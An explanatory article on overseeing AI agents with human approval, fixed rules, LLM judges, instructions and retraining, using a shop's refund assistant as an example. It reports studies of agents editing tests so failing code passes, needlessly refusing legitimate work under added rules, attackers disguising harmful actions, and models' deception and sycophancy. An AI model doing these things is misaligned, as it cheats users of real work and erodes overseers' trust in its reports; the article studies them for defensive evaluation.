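In the tester study, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 5%, so adding their review after the classifier would have raised the total blocked to 89.6%. The study does not report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands.

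Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using another model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain part of the gap.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. Anthropic also commissioned tests from Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier.

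Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. By that reasoning, a classifier could approve routine actions at the shop, while a person would review the €2,400 refund.

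### Keeping the reviewer's attention

People who see a long run of harmless requests start to approve them by habit, which is called approval fatigue. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposal because it is usually right. Critics of approval steps conclude that frequent prompts make a company appear to be in control but give it little actual control.

The simplest response is to ask for approval less often. The shop could let the assistant issue refunds up to €370 without approval. It could also combine related actions into one request, so that a reviewer approves 30 delivery refunds from one summary. But the testers' early catch rate of 17% suggests that fewer requests won't be enough unless each one also makes the error visible.

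Planted test cases show whether human review catches faulty requests. A few times a day, code adds a fake refund request with a known fault, and the gate blocks payment whatever the reviewer decides. The faults should resemble the shop's real mistakes, such as photos that show only two of six machines. An obvious fault, such as a request to refund €1 million, would test very little. Staff should know that the shop plants fake requests, but not which ones are fake.

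Two planted cases a day make 40 over 20 working days. If the reviewers catch 30 of them, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. The shop can compare the catch rates in the first and last hours of a shift and shorten the shift if the rate drops. It should also have a second person recheck some of the refused refunds, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted case.

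Pan wants banks to gather similar evidence on whether each checkpoint catches serious problems, changes what the agent does or only adds delay. He would keep some checkpoints for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, provided the bank can explain which risk each checkpoint controls.

### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess whether a person should get a loan, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The oversight must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

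The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The shop's refund assistant probably isn't a high-risk system.

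Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026), they apply to all financial institutions and include human oversight among the controls that each institution should match to its risks. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes the earlier draft as non-binding and says MAS wanted overseers to have the necessary skills and authority, and systems that make oversight practical. Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth* adds that the draft expected staff to avoid automation bias. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), the first parts of the guidelines take effect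 in October 2027, and institutions have until October 2028 to meet the expectations on human control.

MAS has also published a proposal specifically for agents, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, or SAFR. FinTech Global's *MAS moves to rein in autonomous AI agents in finance* (2026) explains that SAFR uses automatic checkpoints to examine and record agents' actions, on the view that agents now work too fast for people to supervise every step. The framework also covers when to bring in a person. It is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS hasn't committed to making it mandatory. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

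## Should the check be a fixed rule or another model?

The shop's staff can review only a small share of refunds, so software has to check the rest. Some of the checks described so far are fixed rules, such as comparing an order's owner with the logged-in customer. Others use an LLM judge, a language model that assesses another model's output or proposed action. For example, a judge can decide whether a passage supports a claim.

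Either a fixed rule or a judge model could check for some failures. Suppose the shop takes back opened kettles only if they are faulty. A customer writes, "It works fine, but I found it cheaper elsewhere," and the assistant records the kettle as damaged in transit. A rule that requires a damage category would approve the refund. A judge model that reads the message would probably block it, but it might also block a refund for a customer whose kettle "works fine apart from the crack".

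### What rules do well and where they stop

A rule gives the same answer every time, so replaying past refunds is a reliable way to test it. Rules are also fast. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions before they run. Its rules took about 2 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 1.6 seconds for its LLM judge.

Fixed rules help most when a tool accepts any well-formed call. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), 78% of a low-cost agent's observed failures left wrong data behind without an error message. Gates that compared each proposed change with the current database stopped a known class of these failures. The gates added little where the tools already enforced their own conditions.

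Someone has to write every rule, though, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that exact checks of a phone's final state need separate engineering for each task. Rules are also less reliable when there are several right ways to do something. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a collection of over 1,300 web-agent runs, rule-based evaluation rejected many runs that experts considered valid.

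### Rules and judges on unfamiliar actions

Yang (2026), in a second paper titled *AgentTrust*, compared a set of 170 rules with several LLM judges. On 630 actions of the kind the rules were written for, the rules gave the right verdict 95.4% of the time, and no judge did better alone. On 189 unfamiliar actions, including many attacks disguised as ordinary work, the results reversed:

| Check | Right verdict | Harmless actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
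|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |

Yang then added rules for cloud services, knowing what kinds of threat were in the test. Overall accuracy rose to 56%, but accuracy on database actions stayed at 29%, compared with 86% for Opus 4.8.

Yang's explanation is that a harmful action can have the same wording as a harmless one. An engineer fixing a fault and a thief might both run `kubectl get secret`, a command that reads stored passwords. This is a good argument against rules that only match text, but a judge that sees only the command can't tell the engineer from the thief either. Both kinds of check need more context, such as the task the agent was given. A refund on a stranger's order also looks like any other refund, but the shop's ownership rule catches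 it by looking up who owns the order.

In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) gave the same facts about an agent's tools and task to logic rules, ordinary Python code and an LLM. All three decided correctly in all 20 scenarios. Some scenarios combined steps that were harmless on their own, such as querying a database and then updating an outside project page.

When the researchers removed the explicit rules from the LLM's prompt but kept the facts, its accuracy fell to 75%. It blocked four permitted scenarios and allowed a forbidden one. When they removed the Python code's rules about combinations, it allowed four forbidden scenarios. The perfect scores are weak evidence, because the test is tiny and the researchers designed the scenarios together with the rules. But the drops suggest an LLM judge needs a written policy almost as much as code does.

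### Judges that approve bad work

The toy-block results mentioned earlier come from *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023). GPT-4 wrote a plan for rearranging blocks, and a separately prompted GPT-4 judged it. If the judge rejected the plan, GPT-4 tried again with the judge's comments, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then graded the final plans with VAL, a program that applies the task's rules exactly.

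The judge raised the number of valid plans only from 40 to 55 in 100, compared with 88 when VAL replaced it. It accepted 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. Detailed comments mattered less than a correct verdict. When VAL reported only whether a plan was valid, 74% of the final plans were valid, compared with 86% when it also named the first error.

The figure of 38 out of 45 probably makes the judge look less accurate than it was on individual plans. The loop stopped as soon as the judge approved a plan, so nearly all the final plans were ones it had approved. GPT-4 wrote 3.48 plans per problem on average, so the judge rejected roughly 250 plans, and the study doesn't report how many of those were invalid. The figure still illustrates the earlier warning about combining retries with a weak check.

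Judges newer than GPT-4 still make serious errors. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several on 292 web-agent runs that experts had labelled. When an LLM judge called a run successful, it was right 77% to 89% of the time, but it recognized only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. The judges detected agents repeating themselves well (F1 of 84% to 90%) but detected unintended side effects poorly (F1 of 27% to 34%). Only 19 runs had side effects, so the range for side effects is rough. The result is still worrying for a shop whose assistant might correctly refund a kettle but also cancel the rest of the order.

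A judge can also raise many false alarms. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its policies. Code checked 16 of the 20 policies, and an LLM judge helped check the other four. The judge agreed with the human consensus on only 39.6% of 208 labelled cases from those four policies. All of its alarms about the rule requiring customers to confirm a change were false.

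In one version of the training, the simulated customer learned to trigger these false alarms. The number of supposed confirmation violations rose from 133 to 302, and an exact check confirmed none of them. Mishra and colleagues therefore rescored their results with exact checks. They acknowledge that code may miss violations that depend on meaning. For example, it might count "yes, if it's free" as a confirmation.

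### When two checks share their mistakes

Adding a second check seems an obvious remedy. If two checks each miss 20% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, they both miss only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second misses everything the first misses, they still miss 20%. In general, if each check has a miss rate of *m* and the correlation between their misses is $\phi$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \phi\,m(1-m)$$

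*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine LLMs from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is much like the judgement in a grounding check. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the two checks in the example had this correlation, they would together miss about 10% of bad outputs (0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16).

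All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question. Even when the models agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A majority vote got 72.0% of the questions right, and the best single model got 71.8%. Kohli estimates how many independent votes *k* judges are worth with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

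where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. Nine judges come to 2.18 votes, and however many similar judges a company added, the total would never pass 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli drew a third of the questions from those that people disagreed on most. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a similar result with ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

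Samani and Atkeson explain that LLMs can make the same errors because they share a model, training data or context. In one study they cite, every LLM tested underestimated the same property of molecules, so giving some models more weight than others couldn't correct the error. They recommend measuring each model against a reliable reference on the same inputs before trusting their agreement. *LEANGUARD* acknowledges a related weakness in its tests, where the largest Qwen model also judges its own runs.

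A fixed rule and an LLM judge should share fewer mistakes than two checks of the same kind, because looking up an order's owner and interpreting a message fail for different reasons. They can still both fail if they rely on the same bad input. If the shop forgets to replace last year's returns policy, a rule compiled from it and a judge that reads it will both wrongly accept a return after 25 days. The text an LLM judge reads can also mislead it.

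One advantage of two checks making the same mistakes is that they stop fewer legitimate requests between them. Suppose either check can stop a refund, and each stops 5% of legitimate refunds. Together they stop almost 10% of legitimate refunds if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they make the same mistakes.

### Exact rules first, then a model

A system can run fixed rules first and an LLM judge afterwards, but the results depend on how it combines them. The first version of *AgentTrust* had an LLM review every action that the rules hadn't blocked. This reduced missed dangerous actions from 5.4% to 0.8%, but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%.

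In the later version, the judge could only make a verdict stricter, and only if its confidence passed a threshold. On the 630 familiar actions, adding Claude Sonnet 4.6 in this way reduced misses from 6.1% to 0.9%, or from about 21 of 344 dangerous actions to three. False alarms stayed at 2.1%. But on the unfamiliar actions, the combination was right only about 78% of the time, compared with about 85% for a judge alone, because the judge couldn't correct the rules' false alarms.

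The shop should therefore let only some of its rules make the final decision. Whatever the judge reads, it should not be able to overturn the rule that customers can get refunds only on their own orders. A rough rule, such as one that looks for the word "cheaper" in a refund request, should only send the case to the judge.

Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, describe a layered design from Google Cloud. Their example is an agent that processes invoices, and another agent investigates its decisions:

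1. Code checks that the invoice agent took each value from the right source and didn't skip a required step.
2. An LLM reads the company's rules and sorts them into groups. The system stores the result and repeats this step only when the rules change.
3. An LLM checks the invoice against each group. If it suspects a violation, the system runs the same check twice more and reports the violation only if all three runs agree.

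Most invoices should comply, so the third layer usually needs one model call per group. The repeated check raises fewer false alarms but misses more violations. Suppose a single run catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of good invoices. If errors were independent, all three runs would flag 51% of violations (0.8³) and about one good invoice in 8,000. If the runs always gave the same answer, the extra calls would leave the figures at 80% and 5%. Three runs of one model on the same invoice are probably closer to the second case.

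Requiring agreement makes sense if each alarm takes up an employee's time. For a large refund, where a miss is worse than a delay, the shop could send the case to a person as soon as one run flags it. Using a different model for the repeat would probably make the runs more independent, though Kohli's results suggest the gain would be modest.

Omran and colleagues don't report how accurate the layers are or how much each one contributes. Yang's comparison of rules with and without a judge is better evidence for layering, but it comes from one independent researcher and used curated test cases instead of live traffic.

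A model can also do its work before deployment, as in Yu and colleagues' policy compiler. They contrast it with PolicyGuard, which also compiles a policy automatically but needs an LLM to apply the resulting checklist.

### A fair test of both

To choose between a rule and a judge, the shop would have to test both on the same failures and at the same false rejection rate. Otherwise, a check can appear to catch more only because it blocks more.

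*Jev-Guard* (2026) comes close to such a test. It compared its own fast permission check with an LLM judge under the same policy, tools and attacks, and combined each with explicit rules about what the agent could do. The fast check took 1.33 seconds per normal task and the judge took 4.80, but the agent completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the fast check and 57 with the judge. Neither let through a violation that the policy covered, so the test can't show which would catch more of the harder ones.

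The shop could start with several hundred past refunds that staff have labelled. Bad refunds are rare, so it would also need to add made-up ones based on mistakes the assistant has made. Someone who hasn't seen the test cases should write the rules, and the judge should get the same policy and records that the rules use. The shop would measure how many good refunds the rules stop, then set the judge's threshold so that the judge stops the same number. It should also run the judge several times on each case to see how much the verdicts vary.

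Suppose the rules and the judge each wrongly stop 2% of good refunds, and the rules catch 60 of 100 bad ones while the judge catches 70. The judge does better alone, but the shop also needs to know which bad refunds each one caught. If the judge caught 35 of the 40 that the rules missed, using both would catch 95. If it caught only 12 of those 40, using both would catch 72, only two more than the judge alone. Using both could also stop up to 4% of good refunds, so the shop should tighten the judge's threshold until the combination wrongly stops only 2%, then recount how many bad refunds it catches.

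## Should a finding change the instructions or add a check?

Rules and judges act only after the model has made a mistake, so some engineers would rather prevent the mistake. If the assistant keeps refunding kettles without first checking eligibility, they would rewrite its instructions or retrain the model instead of adding a check.

If an instruction gets the assistant to check eligibility on its own, there is no blocked call, error message or second attempt, so the customer waits less. A better instruction can also fix faults that no rule detects, such as a cold tone. Instructions do add some cost, because the model processes them on every call. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a study in which instruction files for coding agents raised token costs by more than 20% without consistently helping the agents finish more tasks.

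Engineers who prefer checks argue that a check works even when the model ignores its instructions. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), agents without rule-based checks violated code-enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the test. Adding the checks made those violations impossible without making the agents less useful, but such checks can enforce only requirements that code can express.

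### What an instruction can change

Telling a model the policy greatly reduces forbidden calls. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 98.5% of the episodes designed to provoke them when its prompt didn't include the policy, and in 14.8% when it did. Much of that drop occurs because a model can't follow a policy it hasn't seen, so the remaining 14.8% is a better measure of how far an instruction alone can be trusted. A separate guard model trained for the task lowered the rate to 8.2% of episodes.

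An assistant also needs the facts required to apply an instruction. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gave agents an organization's rules but withheld the details needed to apply them, and violations fell from 286 to 122 in 300 risky runs. The shop would have the same problem if it told the assistant to refund only the customer's own orders but the order records in the context didn't name the owner. Adding the owner to the records might help more than wording the instruction more strongly.

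### Generic advice can backfire

A prompt change that fixes one task can damage another. Commey tried several prompts on two small models, with 30 cases per task. The extraction task required strict JSON, and the citation task required answers with source markers. These are the numbers of cases passed:

| Model and task | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Longer system prompt | Advice that preserves the task's own rules |
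|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B, citations | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, citations | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |

Generic rules raised Qwen's extraction score from 4 to 22 but cut its citation score from 26 to 9. Llama's citation score rose slightly under the same rules, so a team couldn't have predicted one model's result from the other's. The large extraction gains partly reflect a weak original prompt, which let the models wrap their JSON in explanations.

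Commey ran each case once, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop from 26 to 9 is too large for chance to explain. The citation test checked for markers and expected words, not whether the source supported the claim. A team that reran only its extraction tests would have missed the drop and shipped the change.

### Three checks on 580 scenarios

Naik and colleagues compared instructions with checks on the same tasks. Their benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, has 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and finance. In 182 of them, a tool returns a problematic result, such as an error, incomplete data or an injected instruction. The researchers sorted the agents' failures into five types: wrong tool, wrong or missing argument, omitted call, repeated call and wrong order.

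Omitted calls were the most common type of failure for every model, making up 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's failures and about 47% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Naik and colleagues associate omissions with strong models, but GPT-OSS-120B, one of the weakest in the test, omitted calls almost as often as GPT-5.2 Pro. Wrong order never exceeded 4.4%.

They then built three checks that run before each tool call. One examines the arguments, one looks for a required tool that the agent skipped, and one looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. The alternative remedy was a set of safety instructions in the system prompt. Published gains and gaps give these changes in overall score, in percentage points:

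| Model | Safety instructions | Three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.4 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | −0.3 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +5.5 | +7.7 |

The comparison gives the checks an advantage because Naik and colleagues designed them after studying the agents' frequent failures, then tested them on the same benchmark. The safety instructions followed the approach of another benchmark. The results show that targeted checks beat general instructions, but a targeted instruction might have done much better than the general ones.

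The paper calls the checks rule-based, but all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The same model helped create the scenarios and judged the results. Its verdicts matched human verdicts in 56 of 60 sampled cases. At that rate, about 39 of its 580 verdicts would be wrong, which is more than the 32 that changed when Opus 4.5 ran with the checks. Many of those errors would probably occur both with and without the checks, and so cancel out in the comparison. The greater worry is that the checks steer agents towards whatever Sonnet 4.5 would mark correct, since it also judges the results.

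### Would the failures have gone away anyway?

Without checks, Opus 4.5 passed 429 scenarios and failed 151. With checks, it passed 30 of the scenarios it had failed, but failed two that it had passed. It might have passed some of those 30 on a second attempt without checks, because an agent can take a different path each time.

*SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, shows that one run can be misleading. Two models had the same best score, 0.80, but one couldn't reproduce it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the common practice of reporting a single run and recommends also reporting the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds and the chance that all *k* do.

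Naik and colleagues don't report rerunning the 151 failures without checks, so we don't know how many would have recovered by chance. Suppose an agent passes a scenario with probability *p*, and a tester runs it twice with no change in between. A failure followed by a success has probability (1 − *p*)*p*, the same as a success followed by a failure, so chance alone should produce about as many new failures as recoveries. Naik and colleagues saw 30 recoveries and only two new failures, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

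That still doesn't explain why the checks helped. The two retries they allow might account for much of the improvement, even without the explanations. To find out, a tester would have to let some agents try again without telling them what was wrong.

### Retrying, repairing and rewriting

Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, ran that comparison on text. Four models answered 1,200 prompts on subjects such as health, law and customer support. An automatic scorer rated the replies from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability. Of 4,276 replies, 426 had an overall score below 7. The researchers tried three remedies on those 426, with up to three attempts each:

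| Remedy | Passed, all eight qualities | Passed, five "fixable" qualities | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block and retry without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Same model repairs its reply using the scorer's feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Another model rewrites the reply | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Retrying without feedback rescued almost half of the replies overall, and about 80% of those that failed on the five qualities the researchers consider fixable. Feedback raised the second rate by only seven percentage points. It pushed more replies past the threshold but didn't raise the average final score, which was 6.72 after plain retries and 6.71 after self-repair. In customer support, each method rescued 21 of 22 replies. For faults of this kind, the shop might do just as well with a plain retry.

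When another model rewrote the replies, nearly all of them passed, but their average usefulness fell 22% from 4.70. A customer who asks about a refund and gets a bland paragraph of cautions will write again or phone the shop.

The pass rates also depend on the system's own scorer, which flagged failed replies, supplied the feedback and determined when to stop. The rewriting model was told to satisfy the same eight qualities, so the 96.9% pass rate shows that it learned to satisfy the scorer, whose standards may differ from people's. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to compare the scores with human judgements. For transparency, accountability and inclusivity, 82% to 93% of all replies failed. The researchers attribute this to how LLMs work, but such high failure rates may also mean that the standards are poor.

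In a second experiment, the models handled 400 scenarios with tools, some of them unsafe. Without a check, 10.6% of runs carried out an unsafe call. Checking only the agent's text lowered that to 8.1%, checking the proposed call lowered it to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise its plan after a blocked call lowered it to 7.1%. The fall from 10.6% to 7.1% is statistically significant, but the difference between checking text and checking calls is not (*p* = 0.744).

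The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Checking text cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's unsafe runs from 8.0% to 2.4%, while checking calls cut them only to 6.8%. Verma and colleagues explain that when Claude refuses in words, it usually doesn't make the call either. Checking calls worked better for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 5.6% of runs unsafe, compared with 8.8% when checking text. The checks barely affected how many legitimate tasks the agents completed, though the paper gives that rate as about 70% in the text and 34% to 38% in a chart caption. All three researchers work for the company that develops the system.

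### From a failure to a written rule

Instructions can also come from measured failures. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) turned 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 written rules. The system adds these rules to the agent's context without changing its permissions or blocking any actions.

In their example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. A test fails, and the agent edits the test so that it passes, which leaves the bug in place. The system records what the agent did, at what stage and with what result, then converts the record into a rule with five parts:

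| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| When | The task is to fix source code, and a test exposes the bug |
| Do not | Change the test to get past the failure |
| Unless | The user has asked for a correction to the test |
| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again |
| Apply at | Editing and validation |

The exception keeps the rule from banning legitimate work on tests. The system then merges rules that restrict the same action under the same conditions. It sorts the remaining 15 into five groups, and the agent loads only the rules that fit its current task. The shop could write a similar rule for the wrong-order refund: "When the search can't find an order number, don't try similar numbers. Ask the customer to check it, unless her account has only one order."

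Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks that hadn't contributed to them, with three runs per task in each condition. Every task included a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent was Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Result, of 300 runs each | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
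| All legitimate work finished | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

This is a large improvement for a few pages of text, and the rules increased the cost per run by only 2.5% and the time by 3.9%. The main side effect was over-refusal, where the agent skips or abandons work it could have done safely. For example, a shop assistant would over-refuse if it rightly ignored a hidden instruction in a complaint letter but also declined to refund the broken kettle. Chance can't explain the rise in needless refusals, though it could explain the drop in finished legitimate work from 49% to 42%.

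The tests used one small model and one repository, the Python library Click, so the rules may work less well elsewhere. The reviewers could see which runs included the rules. Because every task contained a planted problem, the results don't show how often the rules would cause refusals in ordinary work, where such problems are rare.

The study also doesn't compare its results with those from other instructions. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites research in which randomly chosen rules helped coding agents about as much as rules people selected. A general reminder to be careful might therefore have produced some of the improvement.

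### Showing the instruction only when it is needed

*Sentry* (2026) combines the two approaches. It stores lessons from past failures and shows one to the agent only after diagnosing a failure in progress. This worked better than keeping all the same lessons in the prompt. The shop's validator could likewise add the reminder about euros and cents only when it rejects a refund.

However, a warning has to come at the right time. In an example from the same paper, a fixed warning about lack of progress got an agent out of a search loop. In a later task, the warning appeared after the agent had correctly selected some options on a page, and the agent then left the page and lost its selections.

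### Retraining the model

Retraining can change a model's behavior without taking up space in the prompt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods and data to correct ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The best methods significantly reduced the faults and left general ability largely intact. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained for and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

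Those faults are widespread, and public benchmarks measure them, but the shop has only six examples of refunds in cents. *LiSA* (2026) makes a related argument about safety classifiers, noting that failures in use are often rare and reported only occasionally, and that repeated training is often impractical. A rule learned in training is also harder to update. If the shop shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14, it can edit a document in a minute, but a model trained to say "30 days" needs retraining.

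Training a model doesn't necessarily remove the need for a check. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) trained two small models to refuse to answer when a runtime check warned them that a tool had returned wrong data without an error message. The models also learned to refuse for kinds of fault that weren't in their training, but they still relied on the check's warning.

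### Testing a fix on new cases

Any remedy built from past failures can fit those failures too closely. Cui, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Ecdysis*, studied this with software that a coding model revises after each round of failures. The software surrounds the agent and manages its tools, planning and context. They tested five models, mostly small ones, on tasks that hadn't been used to make the revisions:

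| Version of the software | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Built with human help, no revisions | 60.2% |
| Revised after each failure separately | 58.7% |
| Revised after grouping failures across tasks | 64.6% |
| Grouped, with other models criticizing each proposed fix | 69.6% |

Fixing failures one at a time didn't help on new tasks and may have done slight harm. Some of those fixes removed a legitimate action to prevent one model's mistake. The shop would be doing the same if the assistant once replaced a kettle it should have refunded, and an engineer then removed the assistant's ability to send replacements.

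Cui and colleagues give priority to failures that occur in at least two different tasks, because these more often point to a fault in the software. But a model can make the same mistake everywhere, so repetition doesn't prove that the software is at fault. In a manual review, they judged that 60% of the one-at-a-time changes merely accommodated a weakness of the model. The share was 76% with grouping alone and 45% with grouping and criticism.

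Fixes also go out of date. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* replayed five logged failures in copies of a developer's project, with and without their fixes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 finished four of the five tasks, and three of those four failures didn't occur even without the fix. The fourth, forgetting to update counts in the documentation, occurred in all three runs without a check and in neither of the two completed runs with one. The older Sonnet 4.5 overestimated time in two of three runs both with and without a written rule about time estimates.

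With only three runs per condition, these results are tentative. They suggest that after each model upgrade, the shop could remove one instruction at a time in a test copy and see whether the old failure returns. This is cheap, since 30 replays cost about $3.55. Without such tests, instructions accumulate. The developer's rules grew from about 4,900 words to 15,100 in six weeks, even though he cut them by a third along the way.

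Removing checks requires more caution. One of the three failures that didn't recur was a command that destroys unsaved work, and no run attempted it. Three runs without an attempt are a poor reason to remove the guard against it. Checks also need maintenance. The developer's guard blocked a harmless edit because the edit's text quoted a forbidden command, and the guard could miss a real command written with an extra option.

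### Why the three trials can't be ranked

The published figures might tempt a team to pick the remedy with the largest improvement:

| Trial | What counted as a failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | A wrong answer or wrong tool calls | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| Dai and Wang | Any abnormal action in a task with a planted problem | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Verma and colleagues, tool calls | An unsafe call that ran | 10.6% | 7.1% |

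Failures fell by about a fifth, three fifths and a third, so written rules seem to beat both sets of checks. But Dai and Wang used a small model on tasks designed to make it misbehave, which left a lot of room for improvement. Opus 4.5 already passed three quarters of its scenarios, and its remaining failures may have been harder to fix. The definitions of failure also differ, so an agent that refused every request would make no unsafe calls but fail nearly all of Naik and colleagues' scenarios.

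None of the three trials compares an instruction with a check written from the same failures and tested on the same new cases.

### A trial that could decide

Suppose the shop's assistant often issues refunds without checking eligibility. The shop collects the failed conversations and sets some aside for testing. It splits them by product and type of complaint, so that near copies of one conversation don't end up on both sides. The same engineers then spend equal time writing an instruction and a check from the remaining failures, and the shop compares six versions of the assistant:

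| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | None |
| General advice | A paragraph telling the assistant to be careful |
| Targeted instruction | A rule of the same length, written from the failures |
| Plain check | Blocks the refund and reports only that it didn't run |
| Explained check | Blocks the refund and gives the reason |
| Combination | Targeted instruction and explained check |

*LEANGUARD* already tests plain refusals and refusals with feedback as separate conditions. The shop could add a retrained model as a seventh version if it had enough examples.

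Every version should handle the same conversations several times. Code can grade most results by checking the final state of a test database to see which refunds went out and whether each item was eligible. People should grade the rest without knowing which version produced them, and no model should both run a check and grade its results. The shop should also include ordinary conversations in the test, to measure needless refusals, delays and costs.

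The number of conversations needed to compare the two remedies depends on how common failures are. Suppose the instruction leaves a failure rate of 20% on difficult conversations and the check leaves 12%. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 330 conversations per version. If the rates in ordinary traffic were 2% and 1.2%, it would take about 3,900. The shop should therefore compare the remedies on difficult conversations and use ordinary ones to measure side effects. Repeated runs make each conversation's result more reliable, but they don't count as extra conversations.

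If the targeted instruction did as well as the explained check, the shop could use the instruction and avoid the delay. If general advice did equally well, the engineers' rule would have added nothing. If the plain check matched the explained one, the benefit would come from the second attempt, so the engineers wouldn't need to write careful error messages. If the combination did no better than the check alone, the shop could delete the instruction and save tokens.

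The test should also include people who try to get refunds they aren't owed. An instruction that works 99% of the time would prevent most accidents, but a customer can keep rewording a request. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a customer who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The authorization gate's ownership rule would refuse all 100 attempts to get a refund on someone else's order.
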